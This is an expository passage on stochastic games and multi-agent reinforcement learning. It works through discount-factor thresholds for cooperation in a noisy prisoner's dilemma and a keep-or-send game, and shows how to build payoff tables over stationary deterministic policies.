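The policy can be right long before the values are accurate. In the dilemma, if all values start at zero, defecting looks better in both states after one update. After the second, cooperating in state 1 has an estimated value of 2.62 and defecting 2.18, which is the correct order, and later updates don't reverse it. The values take 58 updates to come within 0.01 of the correct ones. For any decision process with rewards between 0 and 1, the textbook gives a number of updates that guarantees a policy close to optimal. Rescaled to the dilemma's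 rewards, that number is 111 for a policy within 0.01 of optimal.

### Why memory and randomness don't help

Let V*(x) be the largest Q-factor in state x, taken from the solution of the Q-factor equation, and suppose the agent always chooses an action with that Q-factor. The values of this policy satisfy V = r + βPV. V* satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the policy's value from every state x is V*(x).

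Blackwell's result adds that no other policy earns more, and Grand-Clément gives a direct proof. Suppose an agent that uses memory or randomness reaches state x, takes one more action, and then stops, receiving V* of the next state as a final reward. The agent's past can affect which action it chooses, but the immediate reward and the next state depend only on x and that action. The best action is worth V*(x), and a random choice is worth an average over actions, so the agent gets at most V*(x). Repeating the argument for each earlier step shows that, starting from x, taking any number of steps and then receiving V* as a final reward is worth at most V*(x). As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the final reward's contribution to zero, leaving the policy's full value, which is therefore at most V*(x).

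If an agent in state 2 remembers that both agents cooperated at the last step, it knows that the record is wrong. This knowledge doesn't help against a reciprocating opponent, which will defect because the state is 2. Cooperating would earn the agent 2.214 instead of 3.214. Memory could matter only if the opponent also reacted to something other than the state.

The same conclusion also follows from visit counts. For a given starting state, Grand-Clément counts the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these counts times the rewards, which is a linear function of the counts. The counts that all possible policies can produce, including policies with memory, form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Each corner is produced by a stationary deterministic policy. A linear function on a polytope always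 reaches its maximum at a corner, so some stationary deterministic policy is optimal for that starting state.

The argument with V* gives a single policy that is best from every starting state, which is a stronger property than being best from one particular state. In the keep-or-send game, if agent 1 always keeps and play starts in state 1, play never reaches state 2. Any policy of agent 2 is then optimal from state 1, but agent 2's choice still matters if play starts in state 2. Grand-Clément compares the stronger property to subgame perfection, the game-theoretic requirement that a plan be sound even in situations it never leads to.

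Yongacoglu and colleagues require a best reply to be optimal from every state, while Yan and colleagues require only that it have the highest value averaged equally over starting states. These definitions agree because some policy attains the maximum value from every state, so any policy that falls short from even one state has a lower average.

When the state is partly hidden, a single policy may no longer be best from every state. For example, if an agent can't tell two states apart, and moving left is rewarded in one and moving right in the other, no stationary policy is best in both. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that, for a given distribution of starting states, at least one of the best stationary policies that react only to the current observation is deterministic after every observation that can come from only one state. It may have to randomise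 after ambiguous observations.

### When the others change while an agent learns

These values hold only while the other agents' policies stay the same. Suppose an agent has computed its four Q-factors against a reciprocating opponent, and the opponent then switches to always defecting. The Q-factor of cooperating in state 1 falls from 6.786 to −1, because the agent gets −1 immediately and the opponent never cooperates afterward. If the agent keeps reciprocating, its value from state 1 falls from 6.786 to −1.9. Its best reply is now to defect in both states.

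*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general form of this effect, in which an agent's expected return can change while the game and its own policy stay the same. The literature calls this problem non-stationarity. The probabilities for each joint action stay the same, but an agent that sees only the state and its own action finds that the same action in the same state now has different consequences. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the effect becomes stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies.

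An agent that learns from experience has a further difficulty because its data mix the two periods. Suppose that, for each action in each state, half of its experience comes from the reciprocating opponent and half from the defecting one. In state 1, cooperating then appears to bring an average reward of 0 and to lead back to state 1 half the time, while defecting appears to bring 1. Solving the decision process with these averages gives a value of 1.26 for cooperating in state 1 and 1.9 for defecting, so the agent concludes that it should always defect. That is the right policy against the defecting opponent, but against the reciprocating one it earns 3.8 from state 1 instead of 6.786. The estimate of 1.9 for defecting is also incorrect for both opponents.

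Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent's stored experience reflects a joint policy that no longer exists, so it is misleading unless the agent corrects for changes in the others' policies. The solution of the Q-factor equation also changes as the others learn, so the estimates may not settle even with unlimited data. A common response is to train with a central critic, which estimates value from all agents' actions. This critic no longer averages over the others' unseen actions, but the joint policy it evaluates is still changing. The proof that Q-learning converges to the right Q-factors assumes that all the feedback for a given state and action comes from one unchanging source, and Yongacoglu and colleagues trace the difficulty to this assumption.

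Arslan and Yüksel prove that if the other agents usually follow their policies but occasionally try a random action, an agent's Q-factors shift by an amount that goes to zero as the random actions become rarer. If the reciprocating opponent picks a random action at one step in ten, the agent's value changes from 6.786 to 5.810 in state 1 and from 3.214 to 3.279 in state 2. The proof's method bounds the shift in any Q-factor by 2.286 in this case, and the largest actual shift is 0.976. The best reply does not change, since cooperating is still better in state 1 (5.810 against 5.078) and defecting is still better in state 2 (3.279 against 2.370).

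An agent faces a single-agent problem while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so researchers can restore that problem by having agents change their policies one at a time or only rarely. Yan and colleagues let only one agent learn at a time. Arslan and Yüksel let all agents learn together but keep their policies fixed for long stretches, apart from random exploration.

### When a game amounts to a decision process

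Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three cases in which a game is treated as a Markov decision process. The game may be one by definition, as with a single agent, or by theorem, as when all the other agents hold their policies fixed. In the third case it only appears to be one, as when the others are also learning, and Garrido-Merchán objects that authors often present this case as an exact Markov decision process.

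Translating a game into a decision process is exact if it preserves the value of every joint policy, and so the set of solutions. Suppose two agents on a team each choose 0 or 1 at every step, and each receives 1 if their choices match. With discount factor β = 0.9, a planner that controls both agents earns 10 by always choosing the same matching pair. Both 0 and 1 belong to some optimal joint action, but if the agents each choose between them uniformly at random, they match half the time and earn 5. The translation is exact for the planner, but it leaves out the convention that separate agents need to choose the same optimum.

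Exact translations exist for teams whose members see different things, but they make the decision process much larger. The planner doesn't know what each agent will see, so instead of choosing an action for each agent, it must choose a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. In Garrido-Merchán's rescue example, with two doors and two possible signals, each rescuer has four rules, and the planner chooses among 16 pairs of rules instead of 4 pairs of doors. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible observations, and Garrido-Merchán cites complexity results showing that no translation avoids this growth.

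Conversely, a decision process with uncertain transition probabilities can be a game. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. A second action leads to the same good state with probability exactly 0.7, so its expected value is 7. An agent that assumes the midpoint, 0.75, values the first action at 7.5 and prefers it. An agent that assumes the worst case, 0.6, values the first action at 6 and prefers the second. Planning for the worst case is equivalent to playing against an opponent that sets the probabilities, and both Garrido-Merchán and Grand-Clément equate such problems with two-player zero-sum games. If the opponent sees the agent's action before setting the probabilities, a deterministic policy is enough. If the opponent must set them before seeing the action, the agent may need to randomise,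 as in matching pennies.

An agent that doesn't know how the others will behave could likewise plan for the worst case, but in games with mixed interests this can greatly reduce its return. In the dilemma, the worst opponent always defects, and the best reply is to always defect too, which guarantees the agent at least 0. Against an opponent that reciprocates, this policy earns 3.8 from state 1, whereas reciprocating would earn 6.786.

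## Choosing the discount factors

The choice of discount factor β can change which equilibria a game has, even when the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities are fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma with a state, two agents can sustain cooperation with β = 0.9 but not with β = 0.6.

### Impatience, or a chance that play stops

*Limit value in stochastic games* writes the discount factor β as 1/(1 + r), where r is an interest rate per step. If r is 11.1%, β is 0.9, because 0.9 invested now grows to 1 a step later. Read this way, β measures impatience. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* models farmers' decisions about testing as a stochastic game with steps of one year, so β is the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's, from no weight at β = 0 to equal weight at β = 1.

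In Shapley's original model, play had a positive probability of stopping at every step, and there was no β. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, writes s for the smallest stopping probability and M for the size of the largest reward, and bounds the expected total gain by M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + ⋯ = M/s. Here 1 − s takes the place of β. Suppose an agent cares equally about all rewards, but play has only a 0.9 chance of continuing after each step. The agent collects a reward t steps away with probability 0.9ᵗ, so it values that reward just as an impatient agent with β = 0.9 would. Play lasts 1/(1 − β) steps on average, or 10 steps here.

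In Shapley's model the stopping probability may depend on the state and the joint action. A single β can still represent this if the modeller adds a final state in which nobody receives anything. For example, if play stops with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.2 in another, the modeller can set β = 0.9 and have play move from the second state to the final state with probability 1/9. The chance of continuing from the second state is then 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

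A stopping probability gives all agents the same β, because play stops for everyone at once, but one agent may be more impatient than another and so have a smaller β. If both effects are present, their discount factors multiply, so a 5% interest rate and a 0.95 chance of continuing give β = 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.905.

Sometimes β represents neither. Zinkevich and colleagues used 0.75 in experiments on randomly generated games to reduce the variance of their results. That is reasonable when testing algorithms, but a conclusion about which equilibria exist should then be checked at other values of β.

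### How far ahead the agents look

A reward t steps away has weight βᵗ. Rewards t or more steps away together make up a fraction βᵗ of the total weight, which is the fraction an agent would ignore by considering only the first t rewards.

| β | Interest rate per step | Expected steps of play, 1/(1 − β) | First t with weight below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 4 | 17 |
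| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 459 |

Raising the discount factor β from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon about tenfold. At β = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away would have to exceed 37,000 to be worth giving up a reward of 1 now. At β = 0.99, a reward of 2.74 would be enough. A modeller who wants agents to care about events a few hundred steps away therefore can't use 0.9 if rewards are of realistic size.

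### Errors grow with the horizon

Values are more sensitive to reward errors when the horizon is long. If each reward in the model is off by at most ε, the error in a value is at most ε + βε + β²ε + ⋯ = ε/(1 − β). That is 10ε at β = 0.9 and 100ε at β = 0.99. The bound is reached when every error equals ε, but this does not affect an agent's choice of policy, because it raises every policy's value by the same amount. However, errors that favour some actions over others can change a best reply.

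In the dilemma, a longer horizon can require more precise rewards. Against a reciprocating opponent with e = 0.1, the advantage of cooperating over defecting in state 1 is 1.571 at β = 0.9 and 2.808 at β = 0.99. The advantage less than doubles, while the possible error in each Q-factor grows tenfold. Reward errors of up to 0.078 can't reverse the order of the two actions at β = 0.9, but at β = 0.99 this guarantee holds only for errors of up to 0.014.

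The same factor appears when an algorithm stops before its values have converged. Zinkevich and colleagues show that if the last round of updates changed no value by more than ε, no agent can gain more than εβ/(1 − β) by departing from the resulting policies. They use a threshold of 0.0001 at β = 0.75, which limits the gain to 0.0003. At β = 0.99, the same threshold would limit it only to 0.0099.

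Random trial actions by the other agents also lower an agent's value more when β is higher. If an opponent reciprocates but picks a random action at one step in ten, the agent's value in state 1 falls by 0.976 at β = 0.9 and by 7.19 at β = 0.99, from 52.40 to 45.22. Both losses are about 14% of the value.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose that both agents in the dilemma reciprocate, and let D be the difference between the value of state 1 and the value of state 2. The two value equations are

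V(1) = 1 + β[(1 − e)V(1) + eV(2)],

V(2) = β[eV(1) + (1 − e)V(2)].

Subtracting the second from the first gives D = 1 + β(1 − 2e)D, so D = 1/(1 − β(1 − 2e)).

An agent that defects in state 1 gains 1 immediately, because it receives 2 instead of 1. It also lowers the chance that the next state is 1 from 1 − e to e, which costs it β(1 − 2e)D. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when β(1 − 2e)D ≥ 1. Substituting for D turns this into

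β(1 − 2e) ≥ 1/2.

In state 2 the partner defects, so the agent's action doesn't affect the next state, and defecting is better by 1. So mutual reciprocation is an equilibrium exactly when the inequality holds.

| Error probability e | Smallest β for cooperation | Expected steps of play at that β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.556 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 6 |
| 0.25 or more | none below 1 | – |

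A higher discount factor can make up for noise only to a limited extent. Even at β = 0.99, cooperation requires an error probability of at most 0.247.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every β. Always defecting is also the best reply to an opponent that always cooperates, since that opponent never reacts to the state, and to one that plays the reverse of the reciprocating rule, since that opponent cooperates in state 2 and defecting makes state 2 likely. So the dilemma has two pure equilibria when the inequality holds and one when it doesn't.

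In the game that Arslan and Yüksel simulated, e is 0.3 (their γ), and the 2017 journal version of their paper uses the same value. The inequality then becomes 0.4β ≥ 1/2, or β ≥ 1.25, which no discount factor satisfies. Average payoffs without discounting lead to the same conclusion. Over a long run, two reciprocating agents spend half their time in state 1 and average 0.5 per step each. An agent that always defects against a reciprocating partner is in state 1 only 30% of the time, but it gets 2 there and averages 0.6.

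Randomising doesn't make cooperation possible in equilibrium in the simulated game either. Against any stationary opponent, state 1 is worth at most 2 more than state 2 to an agent that always defects. Cooperating once would therefore raise its later payoff by at most 0.4 × β × 2 = 0.8β, which is less than the 1 it loses immediately. Mutual defection is the only stationary equilibrium, so whenever the learners in that simulation reached an equilibrium, they had learned to defect. The simulation still tests whether the algorithm finds an equilibrium, but it can't show agents learning to cooperate or choosing between two equilibria.

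Setting e = 0.3 would work if the temptation to defect were smaller. If a lone defector receives b and mutual cooperators each receive c, the same derivation gives β(1 − 2e) ≥ 1 − c/b. With c = 1 and e = 0.3, agents that are patient enough can cooperate if b is below 1.67.

### Patience can also remove an equilibrium

In the keep-or-send game, agent 1 chooses only in state 1 and agent 2 only in state 2, so it is enough to value each agent's policy from the state in which it chooses:

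| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's value from state 1 | Agent 2's value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 1/(1 − β) | 1/(1 − β) |
| Keep | Send | 1/(1 − β) | 0 |
| Send | Keep | 3β/(1 − β) | 1/(1 − β) |
| Send | Send | 0 | 3β/(1 − β²) |

If agent 2 keeps, agent 1 gets 1 at every step by keeping, or 0 now and 3 at every later step by sending. Sending is better when 3β > 1, that is, when β > 1/3. If agent 2 sends, agent 1 should keep, since sending would bring it nothing.

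Agent 2 should keep if agent 1 keeps, because after sending it would never receive anything again. If agent 1 sends, agent 2 chooses between a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 3 at every other step, starting one step later. Sending is better when 3β/(1 − β²) > 1/(1 − β), which simplifies to 3β > 1 + β, or β > 1/2.

When β is below 1/3, both agents keep in the only pure equilibrium. Between 1/3 and 1/2, agent 1 sends and agent 2 keeps. Above 1/2 there is no pure equilibrium, and the best replies cycle through all four pairs of policies. At β = 3/4, the value Zinkevich and colleagues used, if agent 1 sends, agent 2 earns 4 by keeping and 5.14 by sending.

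Raising β therefore adds an equilibrium to the dilemma's payoff table and removes the last equilibrium from the keep-or-send table. A high β isn't necessarily the cautious choice, and a result found at one value may not hold at another. In a small game, it is sensible to solve for the thresholds, as here, and check how far the chosen β is from the nearest one.

### Agents with different discount factors

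An agent's best reply depends on its own β and on the others' policies, but not on the others' discount factors. The thresholds therefore apply to each agent separately.

Suppose that agent 1 in the dilemma has β = 0.9 and agent 2 has β = 0.5, with e = 0.1. Agent 1 would reciprocate with a reciprocating partner. Agent 2 would always defect, because its β(1 − 2e) is only 0.4. From state 1, always defecting is worth 2.2 to agent 2, while reciprocating is worth 1.83. Once agent 2 always defects, agent 1's best reply is to defect as well. Averaged over the two starting states, mutual reciprocation would have been worth 5 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, while mutual defection is worth 0 to both, so agent 1 loses far more from agent 2's impatience than agent 2 does.

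Averaging the two discount factors would hide this. With β = 0.7 for both agents, β(1 − 2e) is 0.56, and the model wrongly predicts that cooperation is an equilibrium. When a game depends on every agent's willingness to wait, the agent to check is the one with the lowest discount factor.

In the keep-or-send game, the discount factor threshold is 1/3 for agent 1 and 1/2 for agent 2. If agent 1 has β = 0.9 and agent 2 has β = 0.5, agent 2 is indifferent between keeping and sending when agent 1 sends, so "agent 1 sends, agent 2 keeps" is still an equilibrium. Swapping the two discount factors puts both agents above their thresholds, and no pure equilibrium exists.

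Agents with identical rewards can also disagree about which joint policy is best if their discount factors differ. If one joint action gives both agents 1 now and another gives both 1.5 at the next step, the agent with β = 0.9 values the delayed reward at 1.35 and prefers to wait, while the agent with β = 0.5 values it at 0.75 and prefers the immediate reward. The proof that a team's payoff table always has a pure equilibrium relies on a single planner's ranking of joint policies, and agents with different discount factors may not share a ranking.

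### Average reward instead of discounting

We can avoid choosing β by judging each policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run. This suits a system that runs indefinitely and has no natural interest rate, but a reward received only once does not affect the average. In the slippery corridor, the agent receives its single reward on entering R, so every policy, including never moving right, has an average reward of 0. In the keep-or-send game, the 3 that agent 2 receives when agent 1 sends for the last time does not change agent 2's average.

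In many games, the values approach the average reward smoothly as β approaches 1. Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, multiplies discounted sums by 1 − β, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 for any β. On this scale, the values of the two states for reciprocating agents in the dilemma are 0.679 and 0.321 at β = 0.9, and 0.524 and 0.476 at β = 0.99. Both tend to the average of 0.5. *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* proves that in two-player zero-sum games, the rescaled value as β approaches 1 has the same limit as the value per step of a finite game as its length grows.

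As β approaches 1, policies can behave much worse than values. In the Big Match, one player picks 0 or 1 at each step and the other predicts the pick, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Once the predictor says "1", play ends and that step's score repeats forever. If the predictor says "1" with the same probability at every step, an opponent can hold its average score to 0. The opponent always picks 0 if that probability is positive, since the predictor will eventually say "1" and be wrong, and always picks 1 if it is zero. With discounting, the predictor can guarantee half the maximum score by saying "1" with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β) at every step, which is 1/11 at β = 0.9 and 1/101 at β = 0.99. This probability shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so the limiting policy never says "1" and its average score can be held to 0.

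According to Vrieze and Thuijsman, Gillette published the Big Match in 1957, and Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that it has a value under average reward. To get close to that value, the predictor has to react to the history of play. Mertens and Neyman later proved, in *Stochastic games have a value*, that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a value without discounting.

With three agents, memory can be necessary for there to be any equilibrium at all. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed this in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997). In their game, each agent either continues or quits at each step. Nobody receives anything until someone quits, and from then on the same payoffs repeat for ever:

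| Who quits | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 only | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This game's payoff is the long-run average, and the game has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. If the payoff were a discounted sum, Fink's theorem would guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

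The discounted version shows how the equilibrium disappears at β = 1. Suppose that every agent quits with probability p at each step, and write q = 1 − p. On Solan's scale, quitting is worth q to an agent, because it gets 1 unless one particular other agent quits at the same step. If v is the agent's value, continuing is worth 3pq + p² + βq²v. An agent that randomises must be indifferent between quitting and continuing, so both are worth v, which gives 1 − 2q² + βq³ = 0. Each agent quits with probability 0.074 at β = 0.9 and 0.0096 at β = 0.99. At β = 1 the only solution is p = 0, which is not an equilibrium, because everyone gets 0 and any agent could get 1 by quitting. A fixed positive p also fails without discounting, because waiting for the others to quit is worth (1 + 2q)/(1 + q), which is at least 1, while quitting is worth only q. This calculation covers only agents that behave alike,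 but Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze ruled out all the other stationary policies.

The equilibria that do exist are cyclic. In Solan's presentation, agent 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first step while the others continue, agent 2 does the same at the second step and agent 3 at the third, and the cycle repeats until someone quits. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. At the first step, agents 1 and 3 each get 1 whether they quit or continue, while agent 2 would get 1/2 by quitting and gets 2 by continuing, so nobody gains by deviating. The agents have to know where they are in the cycle, which isn't part of the game's state. If the modeller added a three-step clock to the state, the same policies would be stationary.

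The trouble in both games comes from actions that end play permanently. Solan notes that stationary equilibria exist under average reward in irreducible games, where play can always get from any state to any other. The dilemma is irreducible when e is strictly between 0 and 1, so average reward is a workable criterion in that case.

Game theorists have also looked for a solution that doesn't depend on the exact discount factor. A uniform equilibrium is a joint policy, possibly with memory, from which no agent can gain more than a small amount at any β close enough to 1, or in any finite game that is long enough. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has such an equilibrium for any margin, however small. For three or more players, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists the question as open. Solan and Vieille proved the weaker result that, for any number of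 players, such equilibria exist if a device can send each player private signals during play. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) answers the question for a broad class of absorbing games, in which play stays in one state until it moves to another that it never leaves, as in the three-agent game.

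## Building the payoff table over stationary deterministic policies

The meta-game is a one-shot game whose moves are whole policies. Before play begins, each agent picks one of its stationary deterministic policies and keeps it. An agent's payoff is its value under the resulting joint policy, averaged over starting states. Yan and colleagues take the name from work that sorts players by style, such as tight or loose play in poker, rather than by single moves. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues call it a "lifted" game in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*. With two agents, the meta-game is a payoff table with one row for each policy of agent 1 and one column for each policy of agent 2.

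Some AI and robotics competitions already have this form. *Evaluation and Learning in Two-Player Symmetric Games via Best and Better Responses* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes contests in which each entrant privately submits a strategy. A simulator plays the strategies against each other for many episodes and returns each entrant's average payoff. Entrants cannot adjust their strategies while the simulation runs, so their only move is to choose a row or column of the payoff table.

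### From policies to payoffs

Yan and colleagues' construction has three steps:

1. List every stationary deterministic policy of each agent.
2. For each joint policy s, compute agent i's value Vⁱ(x) from every state x, using that agent's own discount factor.
3. Average the values, giving each state the same weight: Jⁱ(s) = (1/|X|) × Σ Vⁱ(x), where |X| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them.

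In the prisoner's dilemma with a state, each agent has four policies. Each policy's name has two letters, the first for the action in state 1 and the second for the action in state 2. CC always cooperates, DD always defects, CD is the reciprocating rule and DC is its reverse. The two agents therefore have 16 joint policies.

In the cell where agent 1 plays CD and agent 2 plays DC, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects in state 1, so agent 1 receives −1. In state 2, the roles are reversed and agent 1 receives 2. Because one agent always defects, an error probability of e = 0.1 makes the next state 1 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9, whatever the current state. From the second step on, agent 1 expects 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 per step. With β = 0.9, those later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯ = 9, so they contribute 1.7 × 9 = 15.3. Adding the first reward gives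 14.3 from state 1 and 17.3 from state 2, and the average is 15.8. The same calculation gives agent 2 a payoff of −5.8.

In six of the other cells, the next state depends on the current one, so the two value equations have to be solved together. Agent 1's payoffs are:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| CD | 15 | 5 | 15.8 | −1.4 |
| DC | 15 | −5.8 | 5 | −8.6 |
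| DD | 20 | 2.8 | 17.2 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so agent 2's payoff in any cell is agent 1's payoff with the two policies swapped. For example, when agent 1 plays DD and agent 2 plays CD, agent 1 gets 2.8 and agent 2 gets −1.4. This shortcut requires equal discount factors, so if agent 2 had β = 0.5, its payoffs would need a separate table.

Two of the four policies are never worth playing. In every column, CD pays more than CC and DD pays more than DC, because an agent in state 2 always does better to defect than to cooperate. The choice that remains is between reciprocating and always defecting:

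| | CD | DD |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 5, 5 | −1.4, 2.8 |
| DD | 2.8, −1.4 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Each agent does best to match the other, and both prefer to match on CD, but an agent that reciprocates alone does worse than one that defects. At β = 0.6, below the threshold of 0.625, an agent with a reciprocating partner gets 1.3 by always defecting and 1.25 by reciprocating, so the small table is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

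Payoffs of this size are hard to compare with the rewards in the rules. Hansen and Nie, like Solan, multiply discounted sums by 1 − β. On this scale, mutual reciprocation has a payoff of 0.5 and mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. This rescaling multiplies all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number, so it doesn't change any best reply, even if the agents have different discount factors.

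### How many policies there are

A stationary deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and the action in one state doesn't restrict the action in another. With |Aⁱ| actions and |X| states, agent i therefore has |Aⁱ|^|X| such policies, with one factor of |Aⁱ| for each state.

Yan and colleagues swap the base and exponent, giving this number as |X|^|Aⁱ| instead of |Aⁱ|^|X| in both places where it appears. Yan, Zhang and colleagues give the correct formula, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* gives the same count and notes that it is exponential in the number of states. The error is easy to miss in a small example such as the dilemma, where both formulas give 2² = 4. They also agree for two actions and four states, but they differ in the game that Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues simulate, which has three actions and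 two states. Each agent there has 3² = 9 policies, making 81 joint policies, whereas the swapped formula would give 8 and 64.

For larger games, the difference determines whether anyone can build the table. With ten states and four actions, an agent has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, not 10⁴ = 10,000. For two such agents, the table has about 1.1 trillion cells instead of 100 million. A computer that evaluated a million joint policies per second would need 100 seconds to fill the smaller table and almost 13 days to fill the larger one. Adding an eleventh state would make the larger table take 16 times as long, more than 200 days.

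The game is much smaller than its payoff table. A game with five agents, 100 states and four actions per agent takes about 10.8 million numbers to write down, but each agent has 4¹⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

If the available actions vary by state, an agent's number of policies is the product of the number of actions it has in each state. In the keep-or-send game, each agent has two actions in its own state and one in the other, so it has two policies and the table has four cells. Zinkevich and colleagues tested randomly generated turn-taking games with up to five states and ten actions. In the largest games, agent 1 chooses in three states and agent 2 in two, so the table is 1,000 by 100.

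Zinkevich and colleagues checked every deterministic joint policy in such games for equilibrium without comparing whole columns of the payoff table. They computed the values of each joint policy and used them to test whether an agent would gain by changing its action in a single state. This is enough because, as in policy iteration, an agent whose policy isn't a best reply can always change its action in some state to raise its value there without lowering it anywhere else. With ten states and four actions, the test for one agent takes 30 comparisons instead of 1,048,575.

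Within a column of the table, an agent can improve any policy that isn't a best reply by changing its action in a single state. For example, against a reciprocating partner, DC has a payoff of −5.8. Changing the action in state 2 gives DD, which yields 2.8, and then changing the action in state 1 gives CD, which yields 5. An arbitrary payoff table doesn't have this property, because no rows are defined as neighbours. An agent that knows the game can therefore find its best reply without filling in the column, but finding all the equilibria still requires checking joint policies one by one, unless the game has some further structure.

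### Why the table's pure equilibria are equilibria of the game

A pure equilibrium of the table is a cell in which no agent can raise its average payoff J by switching to another policy in the table. Arslan and Yüksel define a Markov perfect equilibrium of the stochastic game more strictly, requiring each agent's policy to be optimal from every state among all stationary policies, randomised or deterministic. The same deterministic joint policies satisfy both definitions.

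To see why, fix the policies of all agents except agent i. Agent i then faces a Markov decision process. Let V*(x) be the most it can get from state x. As Blackwell's result guarantees, some stationary deterministic policy b earns V*(x) from every state x at once. Let d(x) be the weight of state x in the average, which is 1/|X| in Yan and colleagues' construction. For any policy s of agent i,

J(s) = Σ d(x) V_s(x) ≤ Σ d(x) V*(x) = J(b).

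Each term on the left is at most the matching term on the right. If all the weights are positive, the two sums are equal only if V_s(x) = V*(x) in every state.

Now suppose a cell is a pure equilibrium of the table. Policy b is one of agent i's choices, so the payoff of agent i's current policy is at least J(b). It can't be higher, so the two payoffs are equal, and the current policy achieves V*(x) from every state x. The same holds for every agent, so the joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

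Conversely, suppose a deterministic joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each agent's policy then earns V*(x) from every state, so no policy can give that agent a higher average, and no agent gains by moving to another cell.

The proof relies on one policy being best from every state. If states 1 and 2 had different best policies, the policy with the highest average might be best from neither. Best policies can differ between states when agents see only part of the state, and the policy with the highest average then depends on how the modeller weights the states.

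V*(x) is also the upper limit for policies that use memory or randomness. So no agent can gain by switching alone from a pure equilibrium of the table to such a policy, even though the table leaves these policies out. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) defines a best reply as a strategy that does at least as well from every state as any strategy that reacts to the entire history. Hansen and Nie likewise let a deviating agent use the full history.

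Mutual reciprocation in the dilemma gives each agent a payoff of 5. Agent 1 could instead defect the first time it is in state 1 and reciprocate from then on. The table has no row for this plan, because the agent has to remember whether it has already defected. The plan is worth 5.214 from state 1 and 2.470 from state 2, an average of 3.84, which is less than the payoff from reciprocating.

The guarantee covers only one agent deviating while the others keep their policies. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, even though both agents would gain 5 by switching together to mutual reciprocation. The table may also omit equilibria that need randomisation or memory on both sides.

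### What an average can hide

The average J ranks all of an agent's policies, but two policies with the same average can differ from every state. Against a partner that always cooperates, the reciprocating rule and its reverse both pay 15:

| Agent 1's policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 13.21 | 16.79 | 15 |
| DC | 15.29 | 14.71 | 15 |
| DD | 20 | 20 | 20 |

DC is better than CD for an agent that starts in state 1, but worse for one that starts in state 2. Zhu and Lin point out that comparing policies state by state leaves some pairs unranked, and this is one of them. Averaging over the states ranks such pairs, but the ranking depends on the weights. If state 1 had weight 0.6 instead of 0.5, DC would be ahead by 15.06 to 14.64.

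The weights don't affect the best reply, because DD has a higher payoff than CD or DC from both states. They can affect the ranking of two policies that are both worse than the best reply. This matters for learning methods that let an agent move to any better policy, not only the best one. Arslan and Yüksel count a policy as a better reply only if it does at least as well from every state and strictly better from some. By that definition, neither CD nor DC is a better reply than the other, but with weight 0.6 on state 1, an agent judging by the average would switch from CD to DC.

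They define a strict best reply as one that improves on the agent's present policy from at least one state. A best reply is never worse than the present policy from any state, so it is strict exactly when its average payoff over states is higher. The averaged table is therefore enough to identify the strict best replies.

Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues give a separate table for each starting state instead of averaging. In their example, two agents minimise costs with β = 0.5. Each has three actions in the first state and two in the second, so each agent has six policies and each table has 36 cells. A joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of both tables.

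Separate tables do make one kind of error visible. When agent 1 plays M in the first state and X in the second, the printed costs for agent 2 include these:

| Agent 2's policy | Cost from first state | Cost from second state |
|---|---|---|
| R, then W | 14⅔ | 17⅓ |
| R, then Z | 16 | 16 |

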